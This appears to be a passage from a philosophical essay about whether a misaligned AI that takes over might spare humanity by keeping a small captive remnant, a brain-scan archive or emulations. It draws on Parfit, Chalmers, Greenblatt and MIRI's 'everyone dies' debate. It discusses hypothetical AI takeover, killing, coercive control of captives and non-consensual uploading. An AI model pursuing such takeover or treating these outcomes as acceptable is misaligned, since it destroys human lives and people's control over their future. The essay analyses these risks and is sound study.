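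Chakrabarti extends Miller and colleagues' request about reviving people to the whole Earth, asking the AI to make sure first that it can restore the planet, including the ecosystems people live in. The AI could convincingly check this only by rebuilding something while the original still existed for comparison, so a careful AI would have to preserve much of the Earth just to test its backup.

Waiting also causes permanent losses, because a galaxy that has moved out of reach won't come back. If three years of delay lose one galaxy, it is worth waiting that long for a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering something about living humans that is worth more than a thousand galaxies. A young AI that knows little about the universe might well think its chances were that good, though it might no longer think so after a trillion experiments. The value of keeping the option open shrinks as the AI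 runs out of things to learn, so this is a reason to delay killing people. They would survive in the long run only if the AI had no strong reason to kill them once it was satisfied that it had learned enough. Turchin similarly suggests making sure that a young AI takes no irreversible action before it is mature enough to understand what humans are good for.

### Keeping only a few thousand people

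A successor could also keep a living human population far smaller than today's. A 2023 letter to future AIs, written as a reply to Miller and colleagues, recommends this. Its author accepts that humans might prove useful, but says that conserving three-toed sloths doesn't require supporting a billion of them. Under this proposal, a few thousand genetically varied humans would be enough. The AI would keep them in a large space habitat and sterilize the Earth once it had taken everything of value.

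Five thousand people would be fewer than one in a million of those now alive. At Turchin's figure of 10 tons per person, their habitat would weigh 50,000 tons, and moving them into it would hardly delay the AI. They could have children, answer new questions and reveal errors in the archive. For many of the successor's purposes, the first few thousand people would provide nearly all the extra value of keeping living humans.

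In the worked example, if a remnant of a few thousand people were enough to secure the whole benefit of two in a million, the AI would gain nothing more by sparing everyone else, and would save up to a billionth of its resources by letting them die. If sparing them took the full billionth, it would be worthwhile only if at least one part in 2,000 of the benefit depended on everyone surviving. Some of the benefit might, if another power cared how many people the AI had killed. A remnant would also lose much of human variety, since it might have fewer people than the roughly 7,000 living languages. But the AI could store recordings of the languages, so the archive objection applies again to everything the remnant leaves out.

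The 2023 letter argues for a remnant mainly because it would be safer for the AI. It says that billions of humans would never accept AI rule and would keep scheming to regain control, perhaps by building rival AIs. A few thousand people in a space habitat would depend on the AI for their air, and it could sedate them or shut off life support if they rebelled. This is a serious reason for a still-vulnerable AI to prefer a remnant to a full population, though a dormant archive would be even safer. The argument is much weaker if Christiano is right about how few resources an established successor would need to guard against everyone.

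The author also worries that people would keep multiplying unless the AI imposed limits they would find humiliating. Keeping humans needn't strain the resources of a successor that has spread beyond the solar system. Greenblatt estimates that giving humans an entire star after a few decades would use less than one part in 10²⁰ of the resources within reach, and a star could support far more people than are alive now.

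The remaining humans might have miserable lives. The reader who raised Pascal's mugging in response to *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* feared that such arguments would replace a risk of extinction with a risk of suffering on a huge scale, because they may not encourage an AI to make people's lives worth living. In the 2023 letter, the AI may force its captives to do any work that turns out to require a conscious mind. The author considers their unhappiness the plan's only real drawback and expects it to last a few generations.

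## The view that scanned people survive

Some philosophers think a person whose brain was destroyed by scanning could wake up as an emulation and still be the same person, or at least have everything that makes survival worth wanting. The calculations about archives are mostly based on the opposite assumption, that a scan is a record of somebody who has died. If these philosophers are right, a successor could upload everyone without killing anybody, and humanity could continue as a society of emulated people.

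*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* separates three questions: whether technology could reproduce what a nervous system does, whether the result would be a conscious person, and whether it would be the same person as before. Philosophers usually assume the technology is possible and argue about consciousness and identity.

### Parfit's teletransporter

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines using a machine that sends people to Mars. A scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell. It sends the record by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy of his body from new matter. The man who wakes up there seems to remember pressing the button on Earth, and he has the same cut on his lip from shaving that morning. Some people think Parfit has travelled to Mars, while others think he has died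 and a replica has taken his place.

Both sides agree that the replica is exactly like Parfit but disagree about whether he is Parfit. This is a question of *numerical identity*, which means being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls, for example, are not numerically identical even if they are exactly alike.

Parfit starts with the links between a person's mind at different times, such as memories of earlier experiences, intentions later carried out, and lasting beliefs. These links become fewer over the years, and most adults remember little of any particular day twenty years ago. But each day is strongly linked to the day before, and these links form overlapping chains, which Parfit calls *psychological continuity*. Normally this continuity exists because the brain continues to exist. With the teletransporter, it exists because of a recording and a radio signal, and Parfit thinks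 this is just as good. He compares it to an artificial eye that gives a blind person accurate visual experiences. Even if this didn't count as really seeing, the person would lose nothing by it.

Parfit claims that psychological connections and continuity, whatever causes them, are what matters in survival. On this view, going through the teletransporter is about as good as staying alive, even if the replica is strictly a different person.

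He supports this with a range of cases in which surgeons replace a different share of his cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. If they replace 1%, the person who wakes up is clearly Parfit. If they replace all of them, the operation amounts to teletransportation. Anyone who thinks he dies at 100% has to decide what happens at 30%, 50% or 70%. A sharp border would mean that a few cells made the difference between life and death, and nobody could find it, because every patient would wake up believing he was Parfit. Parfit concludes that in some of these cases the question of whether the patient is still him has no answer, even when all the facts are known. Similarly, if a club stops meeting and some of its members start one with the same name and rules years later, people can know everything that happened without settling whether it is the same club.

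In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit adds that if being the same person just consists in facts about bodies and minds, only those facts can give anyone a reason to care. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that being the same person might matter in itself, and make the underlying facts matter too. He also thinks Parfit's reasoning proves too much, because if everything consists of particles, and facts about particles don't matter, it would follow that nothing matters. Parfit replies that he has a closer relation in mind. Someone who knew all the physical and mental continuities, and understood the word "person", could work out whether this was the same person, but nobody could work that out from the movements of particles and a knowledge of English. This answers the objection about particles, but it probably won't persuade people who feel sure that what they want is to be there themselves.

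Parfit (1987) points out in *A Response* that if replication is about as good as ordinary survival, then ordinary survival is no better than replication, and there was never a deep fact for people to preserve by keeping their own bodies. Parfit admitted that he believed in that fact again whenever he forgot the arguments.

### Whether an emulation would feel anything

Parfit's replica has a biological brain and would presumably be conscious. An emulation preserves only the brain's organisation, and if it felt nothing, the original person would not survive in it. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers gives a well-known argument that an emulation would be conscious.

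Chalmers imagines tiny machines that each attach to a neuron, learn to do exactly what it does, and take its place, until a computer does the work of the whole brain. Since each replacement does the same job as the original neuron, the person behaves as before and still says they are conscious. Their consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or stay throughout.

If consciousness vanished suddenly while a brain was being replaced part by part, one replacement would have to be responsible. Chalmers divides that replacement into ten smaller ones. Either the loss now spreads over several of them, or one is still responsible and he can keep dividing until replacing a single neuron, or part of one, makes the difference between full consciousness and none. He thinks the second outcome is extremely unlikely.

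If consciousness faded during the process, a person halfway through might see only in black and white, yet describe a sunset as fluently as ever and believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers doubts that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that the person would most plausibly stay conscious throughout, and that a complete emulation would therefore be conscious too.

In this set-up, patients behave the same way whatever happens to their experience. A patient would praise the sunset whether or not they still experienced its colours, so no patient's report could settle the matter. Chalmers predicts that most people would stop doubting once they had friends and relatives with partly replaced brains. He may well be right about that, but those people could all still be mistaken.

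Other philosophers think that only living things can be conscious. The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs regards the mind as something a whole organism does in its environment. Patheos' *Thomas Fuchs* summarizes his view as holding that life cannot be divided into a carrier body and a pure mind, so there is no separate mind to transfer. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a different reason for doubt. It ties consciousness to the way a system's physical parts affect each other, so an ordinary computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran, though chips wired like neurons might have more.

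Chalmers replies to the biological view that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, and that nobody has found a difference in principle that would let neurons produce it but not silicon. He thinks consciousness is like computing, since a simulated computer is a real computer, whereas a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. His argument covers only emulations whose parts do exactly what the brain's parts did. A successor that made a rougher copy would have less reason to think the copy was conscious.

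### From gradual replacement to a scan

Even a conscious emulation might not be the person who was scanned. Chalmers points out that a molecule-for-molecule twin of him would have the same kinds of experience as he does, but that if someone killed him, the twin's survival would be only some consolation.

To argue that an emulation could be the same person, he imagines surgeons who replace 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. The man, Dave, is Dave₁ after one month, Dave₂ after two, and Dave₁₀₀ when nothing biological is left of his brain. The argument runs:

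1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's Dave.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as the original Dave.
3. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ is the original Dave.

The second step relies only on the rule that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to identify a month in which Dave became someone else. But the surgeons could divide that month's work into smaller and smaller operations, until the loss of a single neuron would have to kill him, and people survive losing neurons all the time.

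One objection is that survival comes in degrees. If each operation preserved 99% of what makes Dave the person he is, about 37% would remain after a hundred operations, and he would have died slowly without any moment of death. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain is replaced over the years, so by the same reasoning ordinary life might be slowly killing people too. He thinks the case for survival is strongest if Dave stays conscious the whole time. Replacing a few neurons wouldn't interrupt his stream of consciousness, so a single stream would run from the first operation to the last, and it is hard to see how it could start as one person's and end as another's.

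Chalmers then considers faster replacement. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so replacing them all in an hour would mean replacing about 24 million a second, or only 0.03% of the total. Doing it in ten seconds would mean replacing a tenth of the brain every second, and it is less clear that the stream of consciousness would then be unbroken. Replacing everything at once, the limiting case, amounts to scanning the brain destructively and starting the emulation immediately. Chalmers sees no obvious point at which survival would turn into death as the speed increases.

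Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the half-replaced brains in gradual uploading may be what allow the person to survive. If workers replace a ship's planks one at a time, most people call the result the same ship, whereas a duplicate built from scratch seems to be a new one. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject the preference for gradual replacement. Chalmers shares that preference, at least as a precaution. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before letting anyone scan him destructively.

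The arguments for survival are weaker when brains are frozen or sliced and emulated later than when they are gradually replaced. This is a problem for the archive objection, because a successor in a hurry would be more likely to freeze or slice the brains, which is cheaper. Gradual replacement requires living patients and working machinery inside every head.

A delay between preserving a brain and uploading it may not matter much. Chalmers thinks reviving a preserved brain would be like waking someone from a long coma, and that anyone optimistic about destructive uploading could also be optimistic about uploading from a preserved brain. He extends this to *reconstructive uploading*, in which a superintelligent AI rebuilds a person from records such as medical scans, genetic material, videos, letters and the testimony of friends. If it rebuilt Einstein this way, an optimist might say Einstein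 had woken up.

Poor records make survival harder to believe, because the AI would have to fill in the gaps. Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall just after his companion shouts something. The companion later tells him what it was, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. His impression is accurate, but it comes from being told, so Parfit says it isn't a real memory. An Einstein built largely from other people's recollections would have many such impressions.

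### Two copies of one person

A single scan can be used to start more than one emulation. Suppose a successor scans Ana and starts two emulations of her on separate computers. Both remember her childhood, and neither has a better claim to be her. If both were Ana, they would be the same person, but they can't be, since one might be asleep while the other is reading. Eric Olson argues in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that if Ana can't survive a double upload, she can hardly survive a single one, because the same thing happens in both.

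Chalmers presents a similar problem using a scan that does no damage. Dave's body, which Chalmers calls BioDave, walks out of the laboratory while an emulation called DigiDave starts up. Intuitively, BioDave is Dave and should keep Dave's house and friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave when the body survives, it is unclear why he would be Dave when the scanner destroys the body.

The usual solution is a rule against branching, under which a person survives as whoever continues their psychology, but only if there is exactly one such candidate. Olson objects that this rule is arbitrary and has strange results. For example, if Martians were harmlessly scanning his brain now and starting an emulation, there would be two candidates. He would then cease to exist mid-sentence, and a new person with false memories would finish the sentence.

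*Closest-continuer* theories avoid this by saying that a person survives as whichever candidate is most closely related to them. The Martians would then not threaten Olson's survival, since his body continues him more closely than any emulation. But Ana's emulations are equally close to her, so none of them is the closest, and DigiDave's identity would depend on whether a machine in another room had destroyed a brain.

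The philosopher David Lewis suggested that in such a case there were two people all along, who shared a body until the division, much as two routes can share a stretch of road. This is consistent with the logic of identity. Parfit responded that because the two people share the stage before the division, each is at that stage fully psychologically continuous with the other's later life as well as their own. What matters in survival could therefore still hold between two different people.

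Parfit's own answer is that Ana has what matters twice over. He tests this view on a case in which a new scanner leaves his body intact but damages his heart. He will die within days, while his replica on Mars will live for another forty years, look after his children and finish his book. Parfit holds that this is about as good as ordinary survival. Roughly the same thing would happen if a successor scanned everyone painlessly, started the emulations and killed the originals a few days later. Anyone who would object to the killings doesn't fully accept Parfit's view, which he admitted he found hard to believe himself.

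Olson also asks what would distinguish moving a person from merely copying one. He imagines that two societies have a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica to answer its questions, because it thinks Wittgenstein has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract visitors. Yet both societies would have to do exactly the same thing. A follower of Parfit could reply that they would also get the same thing and differ only in how they described it. The British society's concern would then be misplaced, since a conscious replica would suffer just as much.

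### People as animals

Olson thinks a deeper problem underlies these puzzles. His *To be human is to be animal* defends *animalism*, the view that people are biological organisms. A radio signal cannot carry an organism to a computer, so if animalism is true, a scanner that destroys the organism kills the person, however good the emulation is.

A common argument for animalism starts with the human animal sitting in the reader's chair, which has a working brain and so presumably thinks. If the reader were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair with all the same thoughts, and the reader couldn't tell which one they were. Olson finds a similar problem with uploading. If the right program could make a computer conscious, uploading Ana would produce two conscious beings: Ana, now in the computer, and the newly conscious computer itself, with false memories of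 being her. Believers in uploading must therefore say that the computer never becomes conscious and only contains someone who is.

Parfit replies to such views that staying the same body may not matter much. He imagines that he is partly paralysed and that his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could attach Parfit's head to his brother's healthy body. People who think a person is a body would say that Parfit dies and his brother wakes up mistakenly believing he is Parfit. Parfit thinks he should have the operation anyway, and many people would probably agree. The example makes it doubtful that people care about remaining the same organism, but it doesn't show that they could do without a brain, because Parfit's living brain survives the operation and an upload's does not.

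### What philosophers think

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, is the newest edition of the main poll of professional philosophers. Of the 1,785 people who completed it, about 1,000 answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

| Question | Survival | Death | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teletransporter with new matter, 2009 | 38% | 31% | 31% |
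| Teletransporter with new matter, 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading, 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The later survey covered many more departments than the 2009 one and left out people who skipped the question, so the change between them doesn't show that philosophers have become more pessimistic. In the 2009 results that Chalmers reports, opinions varied with theories of identity. Those who favoured a psychological theory chose survival over death by 67% to 22%, while those who favoured a biological theory chose death over survival by 70% to 12%.

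Fewer philosophers think that people would survive uploading than think they would survive teletransportation, perhaps because of doubts about digital consciousness. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious and 27% rejected it. Still, more than a quarter of those who answered the question about uploading thought that it was survival, so the view is not eccentric.

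People who have thought about preserving their own brains seem more hopeful. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents claimed to care as much about the person they would be 200 years after destructive uploading as about the person they were that day. The write-up calls this "baffling" and raises the question of whether they would really accept a 1% chance of dying now to avoid a 1% chance of the simulated person dying then.

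### A society of emulated people

If emulated people were conscious and were the people they seemed to be, they could have friends, jobs and arguments much as before. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that digital minds in general could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, someone could live through a thousand years in one calendar year.

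Their society might also be brutal. Software is quick to copy, so the population could grow until wages barely covered the cost of hardware. An employer could delete an outdated mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest version. Shulman and Bostrom think that ordinary software practices could therefore lead to enormous numbers of very short lives. They note that it may be unclear whether a copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Deleting a copy after an hour would kill someone if the copy is a new person, but would resemble losing an hour's memories if it is the same person.

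Those pressures come from competition, and a successor in full control could prevent them or make them worse. It might keep emulations of only the 100 most useful people and run 80 million copies of each. The population would be 8 billion, as it is now, but even on Parfit's view almost everyone would have died, because nobody would continue the memories or plans of the people left out. To preserve people in Parfit's sense, the successor would have to run at least one emulation of each person.

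### Consent and causal connection

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then living will die in expectation, and that there is about a 25% chance of human extinction. In these estimates, he doesn't count uploading someone as a death if they consent to it or would be fine with it on reflection. He does count it as a death if they would not be fine with it, for example because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards.

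Suppose a successor destructively scans Ana and Ben and runs both emulations in equal comfort. Ana agrees with Parfit and is happy to be scanned. Ben is an animalist and would be horrified even after long reflection. Under Greenblatt's rule, Ben has died and Ana hasn't, although the same thing has happened to both. The main theories of identity don't give that result. Both have survived if psychological continuity is enough, although Ben was scanned against his will, and both have died if animalism is true, although Ana consented to the scan.

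The rule makes more sense as a way of counting serious harms. Greenblatt also counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains so that they approve of it, even though their bodies live on. Philosophers disagree so much about survival that there is some case for letting people decide for themselves what they would regard as surviving. Parfit would probably think that Ben had little reason for horror, but that wouldn't entitle a successor to scan him.

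Consent doesn't make an emulation conscious. If emulations feel nothing, Ana's agreement rested on a mistake. Greenblatt's phrase "on reflection" helps, since she would presumably refuse if she knew. The successor couldn't find out by asking her emulation, because an accurate one would report feeling fine whether or not it felt anything. It also couldn't rely on Ben's emulation to approve afterward, since the successor might have edited him. The person has to decide before the scan and have a real alternative. Someone who accepts uploading because the successor is about to dismantle the Earth has shown only that they prefer it to certain death.

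An archive would save fewer resources if the successor respected people's refusals to be uploaded. If the share of people who refused matched the share of philosophers who consider uploading death, a successor that wanted to avoid killing anyone would still have to house more than 4 billion living humans.

Greenblatt's second rule, about extinction, sets aside cases in which an AI later simulates humans who are causally separate from those alive today, or otherwise creates humans who aren't really downstream of them. So if a successor killed everyone and, a million years later, invented a billion simulated people to study how evolved species behave, humanity would still have gone extinct. Ana's emulation is different because it depends on her. If she had learned Portuguese before the scan, it would speak Portuguese, whereas an invented character who happened to resemble her would have been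 the same whatever she had done. Parfit's account also requires this dependence, since an impression counts as a memory of an experience only if the experience helped to cause it.

Consent matters to the second rule too. Greenblatt wouldn't call it extinction if humans made an informed decision to stop existing, or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. Both rules are easiest to apply when someone has both scanned and emulated the person. It's unclear how to count Ana under either rule if she agreed to be scanned and the successor stored the scan but never ran it.

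## The view that an archived humanity is extinct

Everyone who was alive in 1800 has died, and humanity is still here. Conversely, if a successor uploaded everybody tomorrow, and Parfit is right about survival, each person would survive in the way that matters, yet there might be no human beings left. So someone can be sure that their own scan would preserve them and still think that a humanity made up of scans is extinct.

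### Whether "everyone dies" covers people saved to disk

In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba (2024) wrote that MIRI hoped to persuade governments to stop frontier AI development by telling policymakers bluntly that building misaligned AI smarter than humans "will kill everyone, including their children". Greenblatt objected in the comments that MIRI's leaders didn't seem committed to the claim that literally everyone would die. He based this partly on their writing and partly on conversations with Soares.

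Most of the argument that followed was about living people. Greenblatt thought an AI might well let humans live decent lives, perhaps with a solar system or two of their own. But he readily conceded that it was fine to describe an AI as killing literally everyone even if it kept some people as brain scans and sold the scans to aliens. He thought MIRI should probably mention that caveat somewhere.

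Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, distinguished people who are "biologically alive" from people who are "information-theoretically revivable", meaning that enough information about them exists for some advanced technology to rebuild them. He didn't think MIRI's staff would be comfortable saying that AI is going to kill everyone if they thought it was likely to leave even a few humans biologically alive. Leaving people merely revivable doesn't change that message. Bensinger doesn't doubt uploading, and has argued that being destroyed and copied would feel no different from walking through a doorway. He can consistently hold that a person is dead until somebody runs their scan, and that running it would bring them back.

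Bensinger also thinks humanity is unlikely to recover from stored brain states. He gives roughly even odds that the AI keeps no brain states long-term. If it does keep them for trade, he puts the chance that aliens buy them and a flourishing human civilization results at less than 1%. Together, these estimates put the chance of recovery by this route below about half a percent.

Soares took the same position in another forum discussion. He thinks "the AI kills us all" is a pretty good description of an AI saving humanity to disk and possibly selling copies to aliens. But he thinks a stored species could come back. He hopes that if humans reached the stars, they would buy copies of alien species from the AIs those species built, and help the species flourish again.

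Others disagreed about how ordinary people would see this. Kaj Sotala thought most reasonable people would see scans open to arbitrary cruelty as equivalent to everyone being killed, or worse, and any further distinction as nitpicking. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the difference matters a good amount, but his example was humans getting a solar system or two. Linch pointed out that people had different scenarios in mind. In one, an AI keeps some brain states on a hard drive for trade. In another, many people may die in a violent coup, but the survivors live fairly normal lives under AI surveillance. Linch expected the average person to find the hard drive much more alarming, and not necessarily for bad reasons.

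Nobody in these exchanges argued that a hard drive full of brain states would count as humanity surviving, not even Greenblatt, who was the most eager to find exceptions to "everyone dies". However, the participants were only a few people on one forum, and none of them had surveyed the public.

### Species as lineages and as kinds

Biologists and philosophers have long argued about whether an extinct species can come back. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, a single thing spread out over space and time. On this view, a dodo is part of its species roughly as a cell is part of a dodo, and a bird is a dodo because of its place in a line of descent, whatever it looks like. Hull thought such a line couldn't have gaps, because "there is no replication or reproduction at a distance". If wild turkeys somehow produced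 birds genetically identical to dodos, he would have counted those birds as a second species.

On this view, a successor that killed everyone and later grew people from stored genomes would have created a new species that closely resembled humans.

The older view is that a species is a kind, defined by its traits. Few people now hold this view, because members of a species vary too much genetically for a fixed set of traits to define it. Gold is a kind. If every gold atom vanished and new ones formed a million years later, gold would be back, even if nothing connected the new atoms to the old. If humanity is also a kind, an archive that records the right traits contains everything needed to bring it back.

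In *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, Slater and Clatterbuck argue that a species might return even if it is an individual, since a watch is also an individual and a repairer can take it apart and put it back together. They think Hull described how reproduction normally works and then assumed that it couldn't work any other way. They also borrow a comparison from the philosopher Judith Crane, that cars can run on gasoline but it doesn't follow that every car has gasoline in its tank.

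They still think that the new population must be connected to the old one in the right way. If engineers redesigned elephants to tolerate cold, with mammoths as aesthetic inspiration, the resulting animals would depend on mammoths but wouldn't be mammoths. Copying the mammoth's actual DNA seems much closer to ordinary descent. Requiring the same molecules to persist would be too strict, since ordinary species don't meet that condition either. Long gaps also occur in nature. In 2012 researchers reported growing fertile plants from fruit tissue that had spent 30,000 years in the Siberian permafrost. If that tissue had been the last trace of its species, it would seem odd to call the new plants a different species.

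The philosopher Julien Delord thinks resurrecting a species leads to a paradox. If a species consists of organisms of a certain type, a period without any is only a gap, so the species never went extinct and nobody can resurrect it. If a species is a continuing process of reproduction, extinction ends it, and anything scientists grow later belongs to the lineage of the animal that carried it. Slater and Clatterbuck accept the first half of this argument but see no paradox. They call a species extinct when it has no living members, and leave open whether it will have some again.

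Helena Siipi and Leonard Finkelman think the answer depends on how biologists define a species. For example, if members of a species must actually be able to interbreed, revived mammoths could never belong to the same species as the dead ones. Slater and Clatterbuck agree that the definition matters but find this one too demanding, since it would also put living people and their medieval ancestors in different species.

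Even the philosophers most favorable to de-extinction don't say that an archived species still exists. On Slater and Clatterbuck's definition, humanity would be extinct while in storage and might stop being extinct later. Frozen cells would give it the best chance of returning. A brain scan that recorded only how neurons connect would leave out the genome, but the cells of a preserved brain might still contain it.

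Emulations fit none of these accounts well. They have no genomes and can't interbreed with anyone, so a free society of emulated people would be no closer to being *Homo sapiens* than a few emulations that a successor ran for an experiment. But this may only show that the biological species is the wrong thing to consider. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a distant future with no human organisms but many billions of emulated minds, all originally derived from scans, with minds and virtual bodies much like those of people today. Many people would value this outcome very differently from what they normally imagine as human extinction.

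### Types of extinction

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives a minimal definition of human extinction, under which humanity is extinct if there were instances of it at one time and none at some later time. A file that describes a person is not an instance of a person, just as a recipe is not an instance of soup. A humanity stored only in files therefore meets this definition from the day the last living person dies.

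Torres often means something more permanent. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres describes *terminal extinction* as the population falling to zero forever and leaving no successors. *Phyletic extinction* happens when *Homo sapiens* turns into a new posthuman species. The notes to Futures Podcast's *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller* list further types, including, roughly, *normative extinction*, which happens if humanity's successors lack something essential, such as consciousness, and *premature extinction*, which happens if humanity ends before it has finished something important.

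Nobody could tell by inspecting an archive whether humanity was terminally extinct. Suppose a successor stores everyone on disks for a million years. If it then revives them, humanity was never terminally extinct. If it wipes the disks instead, humanity had been terminally extinct since the last person died, even though the disks were the same in both cases until then.

The answer also depends on what "human" means. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Torres points out that an AI could kill every person and still satisfy this definition by itself. By that definition, humanity would survive whether or not the AI had kept an archive. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to that of people today, so the AI would qualify only if it had that status. These definitions may help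 us think about the value of the long-term future, but they can't help us decide whether storing people preserves them.

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Some people think only the process can be bad, because once everyone is gone, nobody is left to harm. They would judge archiving by whether it kills people or makes them suffer, and they wouldn't accept that a later revival cancels the deaths unless the revived people were the ones who died.

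Parfit thought that being extinct would be much worse than the process of going extinct. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is bigger.

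An archive falls between Parfit's two wars. Nobody is left alive, but the future might not be lost. If there is a 1% chance that the successor will restore a civilization with as good a future as the one it destroyed, then someone who agrees with Parfit should put the expected loss at 99% of that future's value. On this view the archive would be valuable, even extremely valuable if the future is big enough, but worth far less than humanity's survival.

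### What people value in humanity's survival

Johann Frick argues in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) that people should keep humanity going because it has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and not in order to create as many happy lives as possible. He thinks humanity is special for its capacities, including complex language, moral reasoning, art and a sense of history, and that it should survive in a flourishing state. He also describes a future in which each generation starts from scratch, unaware that earlier generations existed. The species would survive, he writes, but much of what people mean by "humanity" would be lost.

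A dormant archive might contain the complete history of every generation, but nobody would have a sense of that history or use any of the capacities Frick lists.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns compares preserving the Great Sphinx of Giza, which means looking after the one that exists, with preserving a forest, which means growing new trees as the old ones die. She thinks humanity is like the forest. A successor that stores everyone treats humanity like the Sphinx, by looking after the people who already exist.

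She then tests definitions of humanity on some unpleasant futures. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive but not rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. Humans still exist in all of these, but she suspects most people would say humanity was over. She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this view, humanity would end if uploads replaced everyone, even if the uploads could do everything people can.

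Her reason for including bodies comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Whether humans or machines write the symphonies may make no difference to the universe, but it matters to humans because they feel kinship with their own kind. This is a plausible reason to exclude an AI that nobody has ever met, but a much weaker reason to exclude emulations, since someone who could talk to an emulation of their mother might feel a lot of kinship with it.

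The definition also implies that humanity would end and begin again if a world government made everyone wretched for a century and then fell, and people recovered. Parents would have been raising children the whole time, so it seems more natural to say that humanity survived a terrible century. If so, humanity can persist without flourishing, although flourishing is part of what makes humanity worth preserving.

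Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, thinks that valuing something involves wanting it to last. Extinction shocks people partly because so many other things they value would also end, such as "beautiful singing or graceful dancing or intimate friendship". Singing would end even if an archive held every recording of every song.

| What has to continue | Dormant archive | Emulations run when the successor likes | Free emulated society |
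| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A population of human organisms | no | no | no |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | no | no | no |
| Human capacities in use | no | only while running | yes, if conscious |
| Practices such as singing and friendship | no | doubtful | mostly |
| Human values guiding the future | no | no | only if it has enough power |

The practices are doubtful in the middle column because a practice has to pass from one person to another. Suppose a successor runs an emulated village for one week every century, starting from the same saved state each time. The villagers would sing and argue, but if a girl learned a song from her neighbour, the next run would erase it, so nothing could build up between runs. If the successor instead resumed each run where the last one stopped, the practices could develop, though the villagers would still depend on someone who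 could switch them off for good. A free emulated society would avoid both problems and would lose mainly the practices that need a body, such as giving birth.

The last row comes from a suggestion by Mogensen. People who care about conserving existing things of value will want future beings to resemble today's humans in body and mind. Others may care more about which values govern the future, and won't mind if their descendants become very strange, as long as they changed for good reasons. An archive would not satisfy this second group, but neither would living people in a habitat that a successor controls. Someone who cares only about who shapes the future will think the important loss happened when humans lost control, and may not care much which form the successor keeps them in.

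One thing a good archive might do fairly well is preserve the evidence that past people lived. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would bring everyone who had already died a "second death", since nobody would remember them and it would be as though they had never lived. Whether an archive would also keep them remembered depends on whether a successor that read their letters would count as remembering them.

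It may also matter who has the reasons for prolonging the species. Toby Handfield argues that the most important reasons are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. A woman who wants her grandchildren to take over the farm has such a reason. A scan of her doesn't give her what she wants, and a successor indifferent to people has no such reason of its own.

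### Embryos, patients and languages

All these accounts count against the view that humanity survives in a dormant archive, because nothing is happening there. But inactivity alone can't show that humanity is gone, since many things stop for a while and still exist.

Fertility clinics store large numbers of embryos in liquid nitrogen, and babies have been born from embryos frozen for about 30 years. Suppose a plague killed everyone but left a million embryos in working freezers. Most people would put the human population at zero. Those who believe an embryo is already a human being would have to say that humanity was surviving in the freezers. In biological terms they have a point, because a frozen embryo is a living organism whose development has paused, much like a seed. But the embryos would know no languages and remember nobody, so most of what Frick and Scheffler value would be missing.

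Surgical patients are a better case for the archive. In some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to around 20°C and stop the circulation, sometimes for half an hour, and the brain's electrical activity can stop too. When patients wake up, nobody thinks they have returned from the dead. If machines put all of humanity into this state for half an hour, it would be silly to say that humans had gone extinct and come back.

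Unlike a stored humanity, these patients have intact bodies, and their pause is short and surgeons know how to end it. A longer pause might not matter much if the method were reliable enough. But a sliced and scanned brain will never wake up, and running the scan counts as waking the patient only if the optimists about uploading are right. A whole frozen brain is closer to the surgical case, but nobody knows how to revive one.

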